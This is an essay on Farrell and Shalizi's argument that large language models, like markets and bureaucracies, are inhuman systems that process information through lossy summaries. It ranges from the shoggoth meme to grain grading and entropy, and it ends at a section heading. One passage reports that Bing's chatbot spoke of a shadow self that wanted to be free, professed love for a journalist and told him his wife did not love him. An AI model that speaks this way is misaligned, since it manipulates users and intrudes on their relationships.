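# Markets and bureaucracies as shoggoths, and large language models as social technologies

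## The shoggoth meme and the essays that answered it

Large language models, the statistical systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, model a very large body of text and produce new text by predicting what comes next. Much of the public argument about them concerns whether they are minds, or will soon become minds. Since 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have instead grouped them with markets, bureaucracies and electoral democracies, all of which they regard as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. Their argument began as a reply to a joke about a monster called the shoggoth. In 2025, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they restated the idea, claiming that large models are cultural and social technologies.

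### The monster and the mask

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short horror novel that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931 and published in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find a ruined stone city and work out from its wall carvings the history of the extraterrestrials who built it. The builders, whom Lovecraft calls the Old Ones, bred shoggoths as slaves. Shoggoths were shapeless masses of protoplasm that could grow whatever limbs or organs a job required. The Old Ones controlled them by hypnotic suggestion, but the shoggoths acquired some intelligence of their own and eventually revolted. *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a linguist's post on the blog Language Log, collects the passages that make the comparison with chatbots tempting. In one, a later breed of shoggoth takes spoken orders and seems to converse with its masters by mimicking their voices.

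People were calling the products of neural networks shoggoths well before chatbots. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci's study of 1,271 posts on X, traces the habit to 2015. That year, a Google image technique turned ordinary photographs into slug-like animals covered in eyes, and a Reddit user wondered whether the computer had created a shoggoth. The comparison then was only with the pictures, whereas the later meme depicts the system itself as the monster.

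That meme dates from 30 December 2022, a month after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. One Twitter user had complained that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and so had modified it to make it understandable. Another, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude Microsoft Paint drawing of two tentacled creatures. The left one bears the label "GPT-3". The right one bears the label "GPT-3 + RLHF" and has a small smiley-face mask. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of adjusting a model by having people rate its answers. (The labels are slightly off, as Goujon and Ricci point out: ChatGPT descended from GPT-3.5.)

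The drawing spread in several versions. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the user @anthrupad posted a more elaborate one on 5 February 2023, and later that month Elon Musk tweeted a version that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. The RLHF Book, an online guide to the method, uses @anthrupad's drawing as a diagram of training. The creature represents the raw text predictor, the human face the first round of corrective training, and the smiley on a stick RLHF.

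@TetraspaceWest, the meme's first artist, told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks in a way humans do not understand, and that the comparison did not necessarily make the model evil or sentient. (O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, posted the passage to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.) Many who shared the picture took it more darkly. Farrell and Shalizi attribute its popularity to an influential community of Silicon Valley rationalists who fear that an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people across nearly all intellectual work, would displace or destroy humanity. Roose reported that by the spring of 2023 an AI executive in San Francisco had a shoggoth sticker on his laptop and was calling it "the most important meme in A.I." (excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the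 Shoggoth?*, 2023).

Roose's own reporting had helped the meme spread. On the evening of 14 February 2023 he spent about two hours typing to a test version of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, and he told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript ran to some 10,000 words. The chatbot's replies sometimes used the name Sydney, which was the developers' code name for the project, according to Fortune (2023). They included talk of a "shadow self" that wanted to be free, declarations of love for Roose, and a claim that his wife did not love him. Roose (2023) published his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, two days after the conversation. A friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

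Farrell thinks Roose glimpsed nothing of the kind. In *Kevin Roose's Shoggoth*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he describes Roose as playing "choose your own adventure" with a very complicated answer generator. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, uses improvised theatre as the comparison instead. The shadow self fits both accounts well, since it came up in response to Roose's own prompts. The declaration of love fits less well, because by Roose's account it came out of nowhere. Still, a system continuing a long, confessional, late-night dialogue could plausibly produce a declaration of love without wanting anything, and the transcript alone cannot show whether that is what happened.

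### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a program with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers gather text from the web, out-of-copyright books and any other sources they can get, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token in a stretch of this text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through the many layers of a network called a transformer. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers know which token actually came next, so they can measure the error. An algorithm then works back through the layers and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the next prediction.

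Repeated over the whole corpus, this yields a probability for any sequence of tokens:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Training searches for the parameters that make the corpus as probable as possible, which statisticians call fitting by maximum likelihood. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi 2025) describes prompting as conditioning. The user fixes the opening words, and the model draws a sample from the distribution of texts that would follow them. Farrell's example is a prompt asking for a summary of one of Richard Stark's crime novels in the style of Shakespeare. The corpus probably contains no such text, but the model can still produce one because it treats contexts that look different as similar and uses data from the ones it has seen. Shalizi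 calls this smoothing.

The product so far is a base model, which only continues text. If a user gives it a question, it may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on examples of good responses, so that it sounds more like a helpful person. Farrell identifies this stage with the human mask in the meme. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which corresponds to the smiley. Raters score the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and racist abuse or instructions for making bombs less likely. Developers have since added rewards that need no rater, such as a reward for code that passes a set of tests.

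Shalizi concedes in a footnote to his gloss that post-training with reinforcement learning moves a model, to some extent, toward a different distribution from that of the training text. "A statistical model of what people have written" therefore describes a base model exactly and the product people use less exactly.

Agentic AI adds ordinary software around a trained model. A developer writes a program that lists the available tools in the prompt, such as web search, file access and code execution. When the model outputs a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the running text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The model is still predicting the next token, but some of the text it predicts now causes the program to delete files or send messages.

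### The authors and their texts

The authors come from four disciplines. Farrell works at Johns Hopkins University, in the SNF Agora Institute and the School of Advanced International Studies. Shalizi is in the statistics and machine learning departments at Carnegie Mellon University. Gopnik, known for her research on how children learn, is in psychology and philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. Evans is in sociology at the University of Chicago. Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans are also affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

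The oldest text, Shalizi (2010), is a short blog post that does not discuss language models. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, dated 28 November 2010, lists the expected features of the Singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence outruns human control or understanding, and matches each one to the industrial revolution. (Farrell's 2023 essay misdates the post to 2012.) Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" that a fantasy novel, Felix Gilman's *The Half-Made World*, had brought back to mind. Farrell and Shalizi therefore already had their view of markets and bureaucracies when ChatGPT appeared, and extended it to language models rather than devising it to deflate the excitement.

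Gopnik had separately been describing language models as cultural technologies, which change how people pass knowledge to one another. She saw them as closer to a library catalogue than to a mind. Shalizi took up the idea with enthusiasm and thinks he coined the word "Gopnikism" for it in late 2022 or early 2023.

Farrell and Shalizi (2023) brought the two lines of thought together in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in *The Economist* on 21 June 2023. The essay agrees with the meme and extends it to the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. Shalizi announced it the next day on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth, in *On Shoggothim* (2023), where he called language models "recent and still-minor members" of an older family of monsters. Farrell (2023) published a fuller version, *Shoggoths amongst us*, in his newsletter on 30 June and on the group blog Crooked Timber on 3 July. It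 reuses parts of the longer draft that the two had cut down for the magazine, so it is the better guide to their reasoning.

Academic versions came two years later. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) set out the joint position in *Science* on 13 March 2025. On 16 April Shalizi posted his gloss on the article, the one with the feral card catalogues in its title. It restores material cut from the article and is a good deal blunter, and he asks readers not to blame his co-authors for it. In the same year Farrell published "AI as Governance" in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, which connects AI with markets, bureaucracy and democracy as institutions of governance. The most recent statement, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on 11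 May 2026. It concentrates on the social half of the *Science* thesis and is mostly about how AI and bureaucracy interact.

### The thesis

These texts share the view that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are information-processing systems too large for any individual to comprehend. Such systems condense scattered human knowledge into usable simplifications such as prices, official categories and election results. On this view, large language models belong to the same family because they do something similar to the written record. They are better understood as a way for people to reach and reorganise what others have produced than as intelligent agents in the making.

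The claim that large models are not agents is the strongest of these, in that it asserts the most and would be the easiest to refute. In the summary of their *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues say only that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents. In the body, they call the two fundamentally different and add that scaling, the use of more data and computing power on current designs, will not change this. Shalizi goes furthest in his gloss, where he denies that models have even the sort of goal that a thermostat has. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies does not depend on this claim, because a system could compress the written record as prices compress economic knowledge and also pursue goals once someone puts it in a loop with tools.

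*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) made the same three-way comparison in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. His example of machine intelligence was deep learning, the family of techniques to which language models belong. He argued that all three systems reduce reality to narrow inputs (prices, entries on forms, bits) and then look for patterns in them. They differ in how they get their data: "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge." The overlap with Farrell's work is large, and a reader of Programmable Mutter pointed out to him that his review had not cited Danzig, although Danzig had cited one of Farrell's reading lists.

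Danzig and Farrell disagree about what counts as intelligent. Danzig says people ascribe intelligence to systems that take in information and return something more valuable through an opaque process, and by that usage a stock market qualifies as much as a neural network. Farrell argues in *Shoggoths amongst us* that none of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. The disagreement affects how each would handle the machines. Danzig proposes treating an evolving machine as an agency treats a junior official, with probation, supervision and audits, followed by either wider responsibilities or removal. This advice assumes that the machine acts, so it fits poorly with the comparison of language models to a library catalogue.

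## Markets, bureaucracies and democracies as inhuman information processors

The comparison with shoggoths depends on how markets work, which Danzig and Farrell can agree on even if they disagree about whether a market is intelligent. Farrell and Shalizi's texts rely on three premises, though they don't list them. First, markets, bureaucracies and democracies let strangers cooperate through summaries, each of which stands for more knowledge than any participant has. Second, these systems develop in directions that no member chose. Third, they run on human minds but are indifferent to the people involved. The first premise has the most evidence behind it, and the second raises the most problems.

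### Summaries that let strangers cooperate

According to Farrell, before modern institutions people mostly dealt with people they knew. A villager owed loyalty to a squire, who owed it to a magnate, who owed it to a king. Most buying and selling happened in local markets, and merchants who traded over longer distances relied on relatives, or on fairs where they could get to know one another. Such ties serve the two people they connect, but they are bad at passing on general knowledge because each link in the chain belongs to a different community with its own way of describing things. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and early AI. Simon held that people have a limited capacity to process information and therefore build institutions that do some of the processing for them.

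Markets process information through prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this case in a 1945 article, during a long debate over central planning. Ludwig von Mises had started that debate in 1920 by declaring that "rational economic activity is impossible in a socialist commonwealth", as *The New Control Society* in The New Atlantis recounts. Hayek argued that much economic knowledge is tacit, local know-how that its holders cannot easily write down, so no planner could collect it.

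Farrell's example is lithium. A battery maker does not need to know how anyone mines it, only what it costs, and a car maker needs only the price of the battery. If a flood closes a mine, the price of lithium rises, and battery makers on other continents use less of it or look for a substitute, without needing to know about the flood.

The view of markets as information processors requires only that people can act on a price without knowing what lies behind it, not that the price is right. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the dream of an efficient planned economy. He agrees with Hayek that nobody can plan a whole economy, and adds that the calculation would be intractable for the foreseeable future even under the most favorable assumptions and that nobody knows how to settle what the plan should aim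 at. But he also thinks markets in healthcare and information are always inefficient, and he finds the values that markets embody repulsive.

The account of bureaucracies draws on James Scott, the anarchist social scientist who wrote *Seeing Like a State*. Scott described how national officials replaced "thick" local knowledge with thin standard categories, which made a society legible, meaning that people far away could see, tax and organise it. An official can read a census table about a district without ever visiting it. The categories often fit particular situations badly, and Scott documented horrific results where rulers forced a radically simplified plan on the world, above all in undemocratic regimes. But standard categories also make decisions somewhat less arbitrary, because officials have to apply rules that other people know too.

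Democracy once meant that a community sent a local notable to bargain for it in parliament. Later, citizens came to see themselves as members of a single, abstract national public. Elections and opinion polls roughly measure what this public wants, and the results influence both politicians and how citizens understand themselves. Farrell takes the hopeful version of this process from the philosopher John Dewey. In it, a public forms around a shared problem and uses the state to solve it, turning many separate experiences into knowledge that a government can act on. In the bad version, a majority tyrannises everyone else, or factions quarrel endlessly over what the public ought to want.

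These summaries differ in one way that matters later. A price emerges from many trades, and usually nobody writes it. Somebody does write a census category, and legislators argue over the rules for counting votes. So when Farrell and Shalizi say that nobody can comprehend these systems, the claim applies to the mass of circumstances behind the summary. The rulebook itself often has an author with a name and an office. (How much each summary throws away is a subject of its own, and language models share it.)

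### "Drive" and "purpose"

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi writes that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand and to draw more and more of the world into their sphere. He says "drive" is the best word he can find, because "agenda" and "purpose" are too anthropomorphic and miss how new and strange these systems are.

A person with a purpose can picture the result, choose a means to it, and abandon the purpose on learning that it was a mistake. Shalizi wants a word for movement that keeps going in one direction without any of this. He gives no mechanism, but it is easy to supply one for markets. A mill owner finds cheaper cotton abroad and undercuts his rivals, who then have to find cheap cotton too. Soon a district that grew its own food is growing cotton for export. The mill owners all wanted to stay in business, but none of them need have wanted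 to remake the district. For a bureaucracy, the mechanism might start with a land tax, which requires a register of owners. The register requires surveyors, and the surveyors need a rule about what counts as a field.

"Drive" also suggests wanting, since hunger is a drive. Farrell's phrase "collective tendencies" is safer. He means tendencies that cannot easily be reduced to what particular people want, and he compares them to the pointer on a Ouija board, whose writing comes from several people's combined actions but can look like the work of a separate mind. Farrell and Shalizi's wording has varied a little. In 2012 Shalizi allowed that the market might have ends "to the limited and debatable extent" that anyone can understand it as having them. By 2026 he and Farrell were writing that the older systems lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality.

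The parts of these systems do have purposes. Shalizi points out that planning works inside firms because they have an objective, making money, that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". Ministries have statutes and political parties have programmes. The premise therefore applies only to each system as a whole, and in that narrow form it is plausible. People can bargain with a firm or sue it, but they cannot bargain with the cotton market, though a government can change its trading rules.

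### Running on people

In a 2023 post on Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi wrote that markets and states "actually run on human beings" as well as taking in the products of human intelligence. People decide on every trade, and clerks have to apply every category. This makes language models more different from markets and states than grouping them in a single family suggests. A language model takes in what people have already written, but once its developers have trained it, the computing happens on chips. There would be no market if everyone stopped trading, whereas a trained model would still answer prompts if everyone whose work it was trained on stopped writing.

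According to the 2010 post, markets and bureaucracies are indifferent to people and treat them "like straw dogs", including those whose minds and bodies make up the system. The phrase comes from the *Tao Te Ching* and refers to ritual figures that worshippers discard after the ceremony. The post also borrows Nietzsche's description of the state as "the coldest of all cold monsters".

These systems are cold in the sense of being indifferent, not cruel. By Farrell's account, Hayek admitted and even celebrated that markets are incapable of justice, and argued that nobody should try to make them take account of the people they harm. Some of the indifference in a bureaucracy is deliberate, since a clerk who treats like cases alike cannot make an exception for a friend. People notice this indifference when they lose a job because of a price change abroad, when a form puts them in the wrong category,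 or when they are outvoted. Farrell quotes the poet Randall Jarrell on one of Franz Kafka's heroes, who struggles against "mechanisms too gigantic, too endlessly and irrationally complex to be understood".

The name "shoggoth" follows from these premises. Farrell describes a formless ocean of "thinking protoplasm" behind each system, in which every person is one tiny swirling jot, and each system can put a friendly face in front of it. Lovecraft's shoggoths were also slaves who rebelled, but Farrell mostly leaves this part out. He writes that machine learning will not rise up and overturn people any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have, which allows that it could overturn people as much as those systems have.

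### The Singularity as a past event

In 2010, Shalizi listed six matches between the Singularity and the industrial revolution, writing "Check" after each. He also wrote that the Singularity was over by the end of 1918. Some of the matches are more convincing than others.

Technology was supposed to grow exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses would fail at long-range forecasts. The industrial era fits, although only partly because of exponential growth, which is easy to extrapolate when a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Nobody could foresee which inventions would come. Life was also supposed to change profoundly and disorientingly, in ecology, mentality and social organisation, and few would dispute that it did. Farrell and Shalizi remark that the modern social sciences grew out of attempts to understand those shocks.

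"Annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time" is only somewhat exaggerated. A message that had taken weeks by ship took minutes by telegraph.

The weakest item is the "embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines". Factory hands did work at the pace of their machines, and *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic Marxian response in Compact to Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 paper, describes industrialisation as fusing human collectives with complex machinery. But that fusion was at the level of the factory or the railway and left human bodies much as they were, and many workers fought the machines rather than embracing them.

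The period only partly created the vast, inhuman systems that process information. World-scale markets date from it, but Farrell and Shalizi themselves call bureaucracy ancient, though its size and reach changed in the nineteenth century.

The evidence mostly supports Shalizi on the drive to expand, but "implacable" is too strong. In 2012 he listed things that rich societies keep off the market, at least as finished products. Police protection and elementary schooling are supposed to be free to the user, and scientists and free-software programmers do not produce for sale. The inputs to all of these, including labour, still come from markets. The expansion also has not reached everyone on the same terms. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, his 2023 response to the *Economist* essay, estimates that nearly a billion people still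 live by a mixture of economic arrangements, the oldest dating from around 1600.

The closing date of 1918 does not fit Farrell and Shalizi's later work. In 2023 Farrell wrote that the Singularity began about two centuries ago, and by 2026 he and Shalizi were treating AI as a further stage of what they call the Long Industrial Revolution, the linked technical and institutional changes since industrialisation began.

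A larger difficulty is that the checklist leaves out superhuman intelligence, which is how Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 paper popularised the Singularity, defined it. According to Compact's article, he gave four routes to it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, very close interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Markets come nearest to the network route, but Shalizi says in the same post that his systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so they fail Vinge's central test. The industrial revolution was a Singularity in its effects, because it made the future unpredictable and put people at the mercy of forces beyond their grasp, but it did not produce the machines cleverer than people that some fear.

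### Cases at the edge

A concept that covers markets, ministries and elections risks covering everything. A village market is the easiest case to exclude, because Farrell uses it as his picture of life before the shoggoths. Its prices summarise information, but buyers can also know the seller, the field and last week's weather. Farrell and Shalizi describe how macaques exchange signals of submission, which add up to a rough consensus on who would win a fight. This is also a summary, but a macaque troop is not a shoggoth, so having a summary is not enough to make something one. The change comes with scale. Farrell compares it to a slime mould, whose separate cells can gather into a single body, as local markets "congealed" into the market system. On this picture, a village market joins the larger body once its prices start to move for reasons that nobody in the village knows.

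A workshop with one owner and twenty staff also fails to qualify, because the owner chose its aim, knows everyone by name and can close it tomorrow. If it grows to a hundred thousand employees under the same owner, she sees the company only through reports, which her subordinates write with her reaction in mind. If she pays better wages than her competitors, she may have to cover the difference herself. Shalizi includes the corporation in his list of monsters, and at this size it is easy to see why. Still, she can close the company, sell it or change its aim, which nobody can do with the market system. Premise two therefore has to be weakened from "no member chose" to "no member can fully choose".

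Large firms also blur the line between markets and bureaucracies. Simon imagined a Martian whose telescope showed organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Shalizi cites the parable because so much of a capitalist country would look green.

Even an army, a bureaucracy with a commander at the top and an unusually clear purpose set by a government, partly resembles a shoggoth. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that central command may be only a small part of how big organisations coordinate, and that the rest is mutual adjustment among the parts. Current and former officials told Farrell and Shalizi that the branches of the US armed forces use words so differently that joint operations suffer, and the Department of Defense runs a Terminology Program to fight the problem. The branches are also rivals. If an Air Force proposal is an expensive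 vanity project, the Navy has the expertise to recognise it and a motive to tell its friends in Congress. An army therefore meets the premise about summaries in full, but it meets the premise about direction only in part, because someone can order it to stop.

Language is a harder case. It coordinates strangers, no speaker knows all of it, it changes in ways that nobody decides, and it runs on human minds. If these properties were enough to make something a shoggoth, language would be the first, since it long predates the industrial revolution. But DeLong groups language with writing and printing as technologies of communication, and markets with bureaucracy as technologies that organise people. This matches Farrell and Shalizi's division between cultural technologies, which resemble libraries and languages, and social technologies, which resemble markets and bureaucracies. Markets and bureaucracies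 allocate goods such as housing, while changes in a language do not.

Languages can still harm people. *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* (2023), a blogger's critique of the shoggoth essays, argues that the spread of English has narrowed the older systems for decades, and that people who don't speak English have more to fear from it than humanity as a whole has to fear from AI.

Wikipedia passes nearly every test. Volunteers who have never met write it under shared policies on neutrality and sourcing, no editor has read it all, and nobody planned its uneven coverage. An editor who deletes an article under the rules may not care how its author feels. Yet hardly anyone finds Wikipedia monstrous. This is partly because readers can open an article's history and see who changed what, but probably more because an unhappy editor can leave, while most people cannot leave the labour market or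 the tax system. Farrell says that life without these systems is impossible, but he says it to show how useful they are. That impossibility also explains much of the fear of them, and it should be one of the argument's premises.

### Masters, force and votes

The blogger's main objection is that people control these monsters. Hayek treated the market's obscurity as a fact of nature, whereas in the tradition that starts with Marx, a society's economic base rationally explains its institutions, and the mystery around them is a means of control. On this view, calling a market an unknowable monster helps its owners.

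In 2012, Shalizi wrote that Marx was right that people face capitalism as an "autonomous and deeply alien force" although they made it. But he thought Marx did not sufficiently appreciate that people face every structure that emerges from their massed interactions in the same way, including bureaucracies and democratic states. Replacing the owners would therefore still leave people facing an alien force. Shalizi does acknowledge that there are owners, and he expects "the masters of the system" to claim more and more of what it produces as monopoly rents, now that no rival system threatens them.

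Maoist China is strong evidence that rulers can hold enormous power and still not control the system they run. Provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities relied on those figures when they took crops, and over 30 million people starved. But the rulers had also demanded the grain, and a history that blamed the famine on the nature of large information systems would excuse them. People can steer a system that also drifts in ways they didn't intend, and the shoggoth picture draws attention only to the drift.

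A related complaint is that "information processing" is a euphemism for exploitation. Compact's article explains the theory behind this complaint, though it uses the theory to defend Farrell and Shalizi. Georg Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist, wrote that under capitalism a relation between people takes on the character of a thing and acquires a "phantom objectivity". Compact applies this to language models, which people mistake for independent beings when they are products of human labour. One could make the same point against the word "shoggoth", which also turns relations between people into a thing.

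The 2026 paper handles this better than the 2023 essays. In it, Farrell and Shalizi write that large institutions do more than produce simplified representations, and that these representations create winners and losers. Their example, taken from the historian William Cronon, is the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade. Broad grades of grain let buyers purchase without inspecting every load, which helped all honest traders. But they also let the owners of grain elevators buy from farmers and then mix in just enough good grain to lift poor grain into a better-paid grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how. The vocabulary of information processing suits this case because the owners exploited farmers through the grading itself. It is less suited to describing plain force. Bailiffs and colonial armies that open countries to trade do not work by summarising anything, and the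 expansion that Shalizi calls a drive needed plenty of both.

Democracy fits this group least well. The 2010 post names only markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi's 2012 essay says that even "a thoroughly democratic polity" can be a cold monster to its own citizens, and the *Economist* essay then put electoral democracy on a par with the other two. The blogger objects that the three do not belong together, because people celebrate the market for being unknowable and without conscience but demand that bureaucrats be accountable and that elections reflect the popular will. The reply is that a defeated minority faces the majority much as a redundant worker faces the market. This shows that democracy too can be indifferent to people, but the objection mostly holds on whether people can direct it. Voters can remove a government on purpose, and even rewrite the rules by which they choose it, so a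 democracy can correct itself in a way that no price system can.

The *Economist* essay ends with a politics of balance, in which people gain some freedom by using bureaucracy to limit markets, democracy to hold bureaucrats to account, and markets and bureaucracies to restrain democracy. The blogger asks why democracy should be the one that needs restraining, and suspects that this reflects the magazine's taste. *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* also argues that no such balance has existed since the 1970s, because governments have copied commercial management and voters have learned to choose policies as consumers. The argument rests on a few examples and no measurements. If it is right, it weakens the hope of balance and supports the older claim that markets tend to absorb the institutions around them.

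### What the monster adds

DeLong accepted nearly all of the *Economist* essay and placed it in a history that begins 750,000 years ago at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in the Jordan valley where early humans quarried basalt in teams and ate at least nine kinds of fish. No individual could have worked all of that out alone, but the group could because its members shared knowledge and passed it down the generations. DeLong calls such a group an "anthology intelligence", which language, writing, markets and bureaucracies enlarged. His one substantial criticism is that Farrell and Shalizi are pessimists. He writes that fear of the shoggoths is a third of the story, and the other two-thirds is that these systems make people collectively so productive and intelligent.

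Farrell replied that he and Shalizi agree that nobody can do without these systems, but want to resist their encroachments. They wanted, he wrote, to move the debate away from people who expect AI to destroy everyone and people who expect software to improve everything. Shalizi endorsed the reply. The two sides have since converged. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), DeLong added ideologies, corporations and professions to the list of "slow-AI" systems and described all of these systems as terrifying to people "caught in their gears". In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi used DeLong's phrase for the positive side of social technologies.

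Taken literally, the complaint that likeness to a monster explains nothing is correct. To explain the price of lithium, we need Hayek, Scott and Simon. Farrell's reply uses the image for a smaller purpose, which is to help people think about big impersonal structures. He argues that these are hard to think about, and harder to tell stories about, because human brains attend to personal relationships. The 2026 paper does not try to test its view against the predictions of AGI, because that would bias the test in its favour. It argues that a complex description is more likely than a stylised argument to be accurate, but is often far less useful. So the comparison is a way of choosing what to study, and it would fail if research that started from it kept finding nothing that other approaches miss.

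In 2023 Daniel Davies, who later wrote a book about why big systems make terrible decisions, showed that much of the argument holds without the shoggoth metaphor. In a passage quoted in *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others*, he reads Farrell and Shalizi as saying that current AI is above all "a new technique for the amplification of management capacity". He suggested that the robots may be neither overlords nor colleagues, but "a bunch of management consultants that we've hired". Shalizi called the commentary insightful. *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* adds that consultants have done their most visible work in the public sector, where they teach ministries to imitate companies, and that a model trained on existing management writing will probably recommend more of the same.

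## Lossy summaries as what institutions and language models share

Prices, census categories and election results all leave things out. Farrell and Shalizi group language models with markets and bureaucracies largely because models do too. They call such summaries "lossy", which Farrell and colleagues define as "incomplete, selective, and uninvertible". "Uninvertible" means that nobody can reconstruct the original from the summary. "Lossy" has an exact meaning in data compression, so it is possible to calculate how much a summary loses.

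### Counting the loss

Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining. They follow the complexity researcher Simon DeDeo, who applied this term from physics to societies in *Major Transitions in Political Order* (2015). A coarse-graining treats many different situations as the same. Mathematically, it is a many-to-one function, Y = f(X), where X is the detailed situation and Y is the summary.

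Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The loss is H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The information that X and Y share is H(X) − H(X|Y), and it is equally H(Y) − H(Y|X). Anyone who knows X also knows Y, so H(Y|X) is zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives

H(X|Y) = H(X) − H(Y)

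Suppose wheat comes in eight equally likely qualities, numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Identifying a load's quality takes three yes-or-no questions, so the quality carries 3 bits of information. An inspector sorts the wheat into two grades, with qualities 5 to 8 in the top grade and 1 to 4 in the lower one. The grade carries 1 bit, so the buyer loses 2 bits, and a load of either grade could be any of four qualities. If the inspector kept the top grade for quality 8 alone, the grade would carry only about 0.54 bits. Buyers would know the exact quality of a top-grade load, but a lower-grade load could be any of the other seven qualities.

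The formula counts bits regardless of what they are about. DeDeo gives the example of an animal that has to simplify what it sees. It can safely confuse a lion with a tiger, but confusing a tiger with a tree may be fatal. He therefore judges a coarse-graining both by how much it simplifies and by how well people can still predict with what is left. Counting the words in a speech from *Hamlet* destroys its argument, but word counts are often a good first step towards guessing who wrote a text.

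### How Chicago's elevators used the grades

The Chicago grain trade is Farrell and Shalizi's best example of a lossy summary that harmed people. *Nature's Metropolis* (Cronon, 1991) describes how farmers west of the Great Lakes grew grain for the market on a far larger scale than anyone there had before, especially once they could send it by rail. The grain went into elevators, large warehouses with shared bins. An operator could not put two farmers' wheat in one bin while everyone regarded each load as unique. In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, the merchants' association, solved this by defining three categories of wheat (white winter, red winter and spring) and setting a standard of quality for each. A farmer who delivered wheat now got a receipt for the same amount of the same grade, and could sell the receipt without moving the wheat.

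The owners of the elevators also bought grain, and they could profit from the information that the grades left out. In an invented example using the two grades above, the top grade sells for $1.00 a bushel and the lower grade for $0.80. An owner buys 1,000 bushels of quality 8 for $1,000 and 3,000 bushels of quality 4 for $2,400. Mixed together, they make 4,000 bushels with an average quality of 5, which just qualifies for the top grade. The owner sells them for $4,000 and gains $600, less the cost of handling.

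The entire profit depends on the jump in price at the grade line. If buyers could see the exact quality and paid five cents more for each step up the scale, quality 4 would still cost 80 cents and quality 8 a dollar, so the owner would still pay $3,400. But quality 5 would fetch only 85 cents, so the mixture would also sell for $3,400.

At first the buyers lose, since they pay a dollar a bushel for wheat worth 85 cents. Once they realise that elevators fill the top grade with wheat that barely qualifies, they will offer only 85 cents. The farmer who grew quality 8 then gets 15 cents a bushel less than it is worth, and the farmer who grew quality 4 sees that wheat leave the elevator in a grade that the inspector had refused it. Nobody has misstated a grade, which helps explain why farmers found their grievance so hard to put into words.

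### Central banks before 2008

The other institutional example, central banking, is less convincing. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, which produced apparent stability while instability built up in the housing market. The banks paid little attention to that market, and its instability triggered the 2008 global financial crisis.

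The central banks' mistake was mostly one of attention. A consumer price index that excludes the price of buying a house can show 2 per cent inflation whether house prices are rising by 2 per cent a year or by 12, but the bankers could look up house prices, as could people outside the banks. A central banker who neglects housing can start paying attention to it tomorrow, whereas a miller who buys wheat by grade cannot recover the quality of the original loads. "Precipitating" is also too strong a word, because it leaves out the lenders who made the bad loans and the investors who bought them.

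A clearer example from the same article is the harm done by carbon emissions. Market prices may leave it out, and then studying the price of petrol won't reveal it. A carbon tax can restore the information the market lost by including the harm in the price, but only a state can impose one.

### The blurry JPEG

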